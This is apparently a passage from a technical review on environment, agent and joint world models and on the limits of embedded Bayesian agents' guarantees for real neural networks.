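A program can predict its own actions without having a better model of its environment. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An *environment model* predicts observations for any series of actions. An *agent model* predicts actions for any series of observations. A *joint model* predicts the actions and observations that occur when a particular agent interacts with a particular environment. Each model groups together histories that lead to the same predictions, and the three groupings generally differ.

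In one example, the environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. The agent can reset the state with a fair coin toss or leave it unchanged, and after each action it gets a noisy reading of the state. If readings are right 80% of the time, a reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the state is 1 by four, and a reading of 0 divides them by four. If the agent can leave the state unchanged forever, the difference between the number of 1 readings and 0 readings can be any whole number, so a complete model of the environment must distinguish infinitely many beliefs.

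Now suppose a simple controller always holds once after a reset, sometimes holds a second time, and then resets. There are never more than three readings in a row, so only seven beliefs can arise. The joint model is finite, and so is the agent model, which needs only the controller's three memory states. The joint model can predict observations for the action sequences this controller produces, but it has no basis for predicting them if another controller holds ten times.

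Baltieri and colleagues conclude that researchers who look inside trained networks should identify which of the three models an internal state belongs to before asking whether it represents a belief about the world.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Language models are joint models to some extent, because they learn to predict both other people's writing and their own. Meulemans and colleagues treat embedded Bayesian agents as an idealised version of such systems, but note an important difference in how the trained predictor is used. Developers usually take it as the starting point for a policy, which they then adjust by rewarding what worked in the past. An embedded agent keeps the predictor and uses it to plan. It can therefore learn how other agents learn, whereas some of the opponent-shaping methods described earlier have to make assumptions about how they do so.

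The guarantees don't apply to real programs. An embedded Bayesian agent weighs every universe that a program with an oracle could generate, which no neural network is large enough to do. The bounds would also be too loose to help. An embedded agent's total prediction loss is at most the number of bits it takes to describe the true universe. Writing out a single network in that universe with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, so unless a much shorter description exists, the agent could predict badly for longer than anybody would run it. The convergence theorems guarantee only that the agents eventually get close to equilibrium, with no limit on how long that takes.

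Assuming unlimited computing power also removes some of the questions that make embedded agents interesting. A real program could gain by rewriting itself to run faster or by getting more memory, which would change the thing it is trying to predict. Wyeth and Hutter call the lack of computational limits the main weakness of AIXI with reflective oracles, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.
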